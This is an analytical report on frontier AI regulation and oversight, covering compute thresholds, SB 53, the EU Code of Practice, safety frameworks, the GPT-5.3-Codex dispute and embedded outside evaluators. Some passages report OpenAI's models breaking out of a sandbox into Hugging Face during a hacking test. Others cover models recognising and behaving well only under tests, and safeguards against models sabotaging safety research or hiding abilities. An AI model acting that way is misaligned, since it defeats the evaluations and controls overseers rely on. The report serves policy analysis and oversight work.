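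Only two models on the list exceed 10^26. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still wrote of "only a handful". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, depending on how fast investment grows and how many companies stay near the frontier. It counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it would be a single entry. The low end of the range looks safer to me than the middle, but only because developers rarely publish the numbers that would confirm a higher count.

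OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have almost certainly all passed the state threshold, since each has enough chips to do a 10^26-operation training run in days or weeks. They or their parent companies also have far more than $500 million in revenue. A few other developers, including Chinese ones, may have joined them.

The lower EU level covers many more developers. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). That count leaves out companies that had already complied. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. A full list would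 replace much of the guesswork, although the Commission may withhold trade secrets.

Some well-known models, such as DeepSeek V3, don't meet any of the four laws' thresholds. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, are probably also below 10^25, and it found no image generator above that level. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include most of the models in the table.

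### The case for compute thresholds and against them

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A regulator can apply a threshold before a model exists, at little cost, and without agreeing with the developer about what counts as dangerous. Small companies can ignore the threshold because they can't afford to train a model that reaches it. Heim and Koessler proposed it as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look, and thought decisions about safeguards should depend on tests of what a model can do.

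Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to be useful. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones as data and training methods improve. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures of risk.

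Evidence since then supports her view that the link between compute and capability is weak. In Epoch AI's test of its own method, DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Some of that difference is error in the method, but a skilled team can clearly get well above the usual capability for a given amount of compute.

Falling costs mean that more companies pass a fixed compute threshold each year, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either raise it or cope with a large number of models. But better methods mean that a given dangerous capability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The right choice depends on whether a law is meant to follow the leading developers or to catch every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon. The EU definition follows the leading developers, and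 the Act tells the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, still has 10^25.

Distillation is a more direct problem, because the EU count leaves out the larger model's training. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. At recent rental prices, $5 million buys around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. The amendments adopted California's definition, which has no such provision, so both states now cover a distilled model only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

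OpenAI's o1 and o3 do better when they use more compute after training to work longer on a question, so Epoch AI wouldn't estimate their training compute from their scores. It still thinks both are probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI seems to have built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. So far, long reasoning has mostly improved models that already met that threshold. DeepSeek's R1 is the important exception, since its base model was well below it.

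I think these criticisms matter more for the state laws than for the EU's. A European regulator can designate a small but capable model and exempt a large but ordinary one. The state laws rely on the threshold alone, so only a change in the law or, in New York, perhaps new rules could correct its mistakes.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should single out companies rather than individual models, for example by their annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks arise from how a company operates as a whole. Its security affects whether a thief can steal its models, and an employee who wants to report a danger needs protection whichever model the danger comes from. Regulating by company also avoids arguments over whether a distilled or fine-tuned version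 is a new model.

A spending test would need careful accounting rules. A broad test would cover Tesla, which spends heavily on AI chips for self-driving cars but doesn't develop frontier language models. A narrow test would give companies a reason to book their research under another heading. Both a spending test and a compute threshold would miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

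The state laws already combine the two approaches. They cover a company only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then depend on its revenue. Some EU duties also apply to the company as a whole, such as having a copyright policy, which a provider can write once for all its models. A spending test like the one New York dropped would fit this structure fairly easily, and would close the gap for well-funded start-ups without covering companies that have never trained a large model.

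## What developers must publish and report

A developer above the thresholds meets most of its duties by writing documents. One example is a Californian company with $5 billion in annual revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in the United States and the EU. The model exceeds the American and European thresholds, and the company's revenue exceeds California's $500 million line, so all the duties apply. The EU entries below assume that the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments for meeting the AI Act.

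| Document | Who receives it | When | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public (California); the AI Office (EU) | Before release, with a review every year | California: trade secrets and security-sensitive details. EU: nothing |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The public doesn't see it |
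| Model report | The AI Office | By release, though parts can follow up to 15 working days later | Only what national-security law protects |
| Transparency report | The public | At or before release | The same as for California's framework |
| Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services; the AI Office | Between 24 hours and 15 days | The public doesn't see it |

### The framework and the risk assessment

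A large developer publishes its safety framework first, because the later documents report on how the company applied it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must address. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets almost no minimum standards and does not let the state reject a framework for being weak. Readers can check whether the framework covers all ten topics and defines its thresholds precisely enough to tell whether a model has crossed them.

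The EU's equivalent is more prescriptive. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories must divide risk into tiers, say which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. They also accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. One document can cover both the Code's requirements and California's. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, combines them in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

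Before release, the company tests the model against its framework. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Code covers similar dangers and adds large-scale harmful manipulation. Under both, the company chooses most of the tests, runs them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

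### The model report and the transparency report

The model report gives the AI Office the reasoning behind that decision. It describes the model and its expected use, why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes test results, safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, which may be the most useful part of the report for a reviewer. An official can use these to judge whether the test was any good, which is hard to do from a percentage. However, five examples are unlikely to reveal a rare failure, and the official still depends on the company to choose them at random.

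The public gets much less information. California law requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a new model. If they black out a passage, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could ask for that version later, but the public can only judge whether the stated reason sounds plausible.

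Transparency reports don't have to state training compute, the number that determines whether the law applies to a model. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The duty to publish also begins only when a company makes the model available to others, and giving it to an outside group mainly for testing doesn't count. Companies cover models used only by their own staff in the confidential summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final changes.

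### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Event | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | SB 53 |
| Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | SB 53 |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU Code |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | EU Code |
| Death of a person | 10 days | EU Code |
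| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU Code |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police. Under the Code, the period starts when the developer learns, or in some cases reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

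The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, a signatory must tell the AI Office within five days. SB 53 counts the same theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the thief could be running the model anywhere.

Another limit of the reporting duty emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the software company Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations. The first reason is close to the law's text, but the second reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion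 applies only to the clause on models that deceive their own developer, and only in tests designed to provoke that behaviour, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. It is harder to say whether the models' conduct met the rest of that clause, which requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites a Politico story. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. With only days left in the legislative session, it was unclear whether a change could pass in time.

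Californians won't see individual incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. A low number of incidents in that summary could mean that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong didn't meet the definition of a reportable incident.

### Employees who report problems

The company writes all these documents, so employees are the main independent source on whether they are true. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous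 internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the law doesn't protect reports to journalists or campaign groups, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it. An engineer who schedules training runs and knows that the company understated a model's compute probably isn't a covered employee either, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors.

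A good policy may also have little effect in practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### What signing the EU Code changes

The AI Act requires everyone who sells a systemic-risk model in the EU to assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code sets out one accepted way of meeting these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. The AI Office can still find that a signatory that adheres to the Code has broken the Act.

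According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign must therefore still write a risk assessment, and must persuade the AI Office that a different kind of assessment is good enough.

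By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Meta declined to sign any of the chapters. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, as it announced it would in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

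Many of the 21 signatories have no systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them yet. Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI listed with models above 10^25 FLOP, four (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral) signed in full and xAI signed in part. The other seven (Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco, Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei) aren't on the list of signatories. Some of these seven may not offer their largest models in the EU, in which case they have nothing to demonstrate.

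### A standard the company can rewrite

Both systems rely on a framework that the developer writes. SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer decides which commitments to include. A cautious company that sets strict limits therefore takes on much more legal risk than one that sets vague limits, because it can break the law by missing any one of them. The developer can also change the framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

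Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example of such a change. Since 2023 the company had pledged to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

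Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause would achieve little if others carried on. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that had paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without action by governments or the whole industry. The argument has some merit, because a pledge offers no protection if a company would abandon it under pressure. But the new condition is harder for outsiders to check than the old pledge, which depended on safeguards they could at least ask to see. It depends partly on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, and competitors' unreleased models are secret.

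The Future of Life Institute's panel urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, sometimes by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). SB 53 wouldn't have prevented any of these changes.

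### Scoring the frameworks and the companies

Several groups have tried to judge developers by a common standard instead of each company's own. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practice found for each criterion would have scored only 52%, so the gaps weren't only due to a few weak companies. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate.

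In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues searched public material for evidence that each of 16 companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration beginning in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

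The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

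| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | EU Code, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Signed all |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed all |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed all (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Not signed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D- | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not signed |
| xAI | F | D | Signed safety chapter |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
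| Mistral | F | F | Signed all |

Mistral signed the whole Code and came last in the panel's ranking, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The panel marked Mistral down for not publishing a full framework, which the Code doesn't require, and this may be part of the explanation. Under the Code, a company must give its framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have a sound framework that the panel never saw, though the panel also found poor results on safety benchmarks, which makes this doubtful.

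All three exercises have that problem because they measure what a company has disclosed. A zero for protecting model weights can mean that the company has poor security, or that it has good security and sensibly won't describe it to potential thieves. A company can just as easily score well by writing an excellent framework and then ignoring it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the index doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

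The grades also depend on the institute's choice of indicators, which include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the seven agreed or that they were deeply divided. The index also assesses frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were unrelated. The low scores are still hard to dismiss as a product of the method, because the same companies mostly do well or badly across very different indicators.

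### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious software flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

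OpenAI had prepared for customers who might misuse the model by automatically monitoring conversations and checking some users' identities. But The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework also calls for safeguards against a High model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, breaking its own framework and therefore California's law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

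OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

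Two admissions in the system card weaken this reply. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as a public benchmark of computer tasks. It had taken the cautious view on hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out, but it treated a lack of evidence as reason enough not to do the same for autonomy. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and wouldn't be adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework can require. If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had more or less acknowledged failing to meet it, at least for use inside the company.

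Whether it applied depends on how the framework is read. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed its reading on the day of release, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. That openness would help against a charge of misleading the public, because SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. But the exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework originally meant and whether OpenAI's explanation in fact amended it.

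OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations to train. In its statement to Nolan, the company didn't argue that the model was below that level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company follow a plan it chose itself and be honest about it.

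Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so the Midas Project couldn't take its reading of the framework to court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling has settled which reading was right.

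## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Both sides in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on documents OpenAI wrote about its own model. Outsiders can get better evidence by testing a model, auditing the company's records, or working inside the company for a while to observe what it does. Evaluators often combine these methods, but each needs a different kind of access.

| Activity | Access needed | What it can establish | What it misses |
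|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's capabilities | The ordinary interface at least; ideally a version without safeguards, or the weights | That a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | Abilities the testers failed to draw out; how the company itself uses the model |
| Auditing procedures | Internal records, unredacted reports and interviews | Whether the company did what its safety framework promises | Whether the framework is any good; anything nobody wrote down |
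| Observing from inside | Unreleased models, training logs, internal messages and free contact with staff | How the company makes decisions, and problems that arise during training | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

A tester who uses the ordinary interface also runs into the model's safeguards. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. To measure what the model can do, testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters on its inputs and outputs switched off. A thief who stole the weights and retrained them a little would have roughly the same version. Testers who have the weights can do this retraining themselves or examine the network's internal activity, but developers of closed models seldom share the weights because they could never undo a leak.

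An auditor can find faults without running the model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the danger from automated research as very low. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and a summary that counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. This kind of audit depends on material the company supplies. For an earlier review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

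The main argument for having outside testers work inside the company is that they used to get a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the company may have been using the model internally for a long time by then. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that tests of finished models couldn't have caught problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

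### What a passing test is worth

Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This casts much more doubt on a pass than on a fail. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test can evidently carry one out, but a model that behaves well may either be safe or have detected the test.

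Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and their test detects 90% of models with that tendency and never flags a harmless one. A pass then lowers the chance to about 1%. But if dangerous models recognise the test half the time, and behave well whenever they do, the test detects only 45% of them and a pass lowers the chance to only about 6%. If they always recognise the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

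Evaluators don't know how often models recognise that they are being tested, so they can't simply correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Testers can make their tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning, or compare its test behaviour with records of real use. The last two require access that ordinary customers don't have.

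Tests can miss rare failures even when a model never recognises that it is being tested. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

### The government institutes

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test frontier models, but neither has the legal power to demand that developers hand over a model. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department.

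CAISI and the British testers get closed models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 that covered access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the British testers versions of its models that did not refuse requests and had let them switch off some safeguards. It also said CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with another attack, the testers could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

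The full agreements aren't public, so it is unclear how far a developer can delay or edit a report. An institute that needs goodwill to see the developer's next model also has a reason to be tactful about the current one. The British institute says it doesn't intend its tests as a declaration that any system is safe. Open models can be tested without the developer's consent, as CAISI did in 2025 when it downloaded DeepSeek's weights and tested the models on its own machines.

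### Laws and pledges that call for outside checks

Illinois' yearly audits of large frontier developers don't start until January 2028. Until then, none of the three state laws requires an independent check of what a company reports about itself.

In Europe, signatories to the Code of Practice normally have to use independent evaluators before they release a systemic-risk model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified. The AI Office can also compel developers to give it access to a model for its own evaluations.

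Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who should check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which would have encouraged companies to volunteer but also to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors, and limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited.

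The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, quotes the accord's wording that companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could comply by hiring someone to test a model without letting an auditor see its records.

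Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them to work inside the leading developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". But by November their access still depended on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

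### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Both companies now have agreements with named evaluators, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
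| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying agreed models and claims | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm certain facts learned from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

Anthropic announced new access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

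Anthropic is setting up three levels of terms for outside evaluators, and METR has the most generous. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Shortly before, METR had worked on weaker terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed its whole review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

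OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer didn't intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

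The restrictions on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff may matter most. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo is also restricted in how it uses what approved staff tell it, according to its own summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

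Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model, but the public report can cover only released ones. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A serious problem with an unreleased model would reach people who could act on it, but the public wouldn't learn of it from the report.

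OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

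Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees slower to answer evaluators' questions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

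In the most informative outside evaluation of 2026 so far, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its findings contradicted part of Anthropic's August risk report. The study began before the September pledges and was separate from the employee-like access METR later received.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), four METR researchers worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, which researchers without internal access couldn't have included.

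METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain.

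The headline number also depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI later found only a small acceleration within the company on a similar measure.

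Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. That is well inside METR's interval, so the two estimates are largely consistent. METR disagreed with the August risk report, however, and said its public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

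In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

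Outsiders can't properly check METR's work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also denied a few of METR's requests for data. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, which makes the independence of evaluators much more important.

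### Independence, payment and liability

Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't determine whether an evaluator is independent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress tried to limit this conflict of interest through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor. The audit firm can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and its lead partner must rotate off after five years. Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. A public oversight board inspects the auditors, and investors in a share offering can sue them over false accounts they certified.

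AI evaluators have adopted only parts of this system, mostly voluntarily. METR takes no payment from developers, although it accepts free access and computing credits. It relies on donations and in August reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors during the project. The researcher declined, and METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

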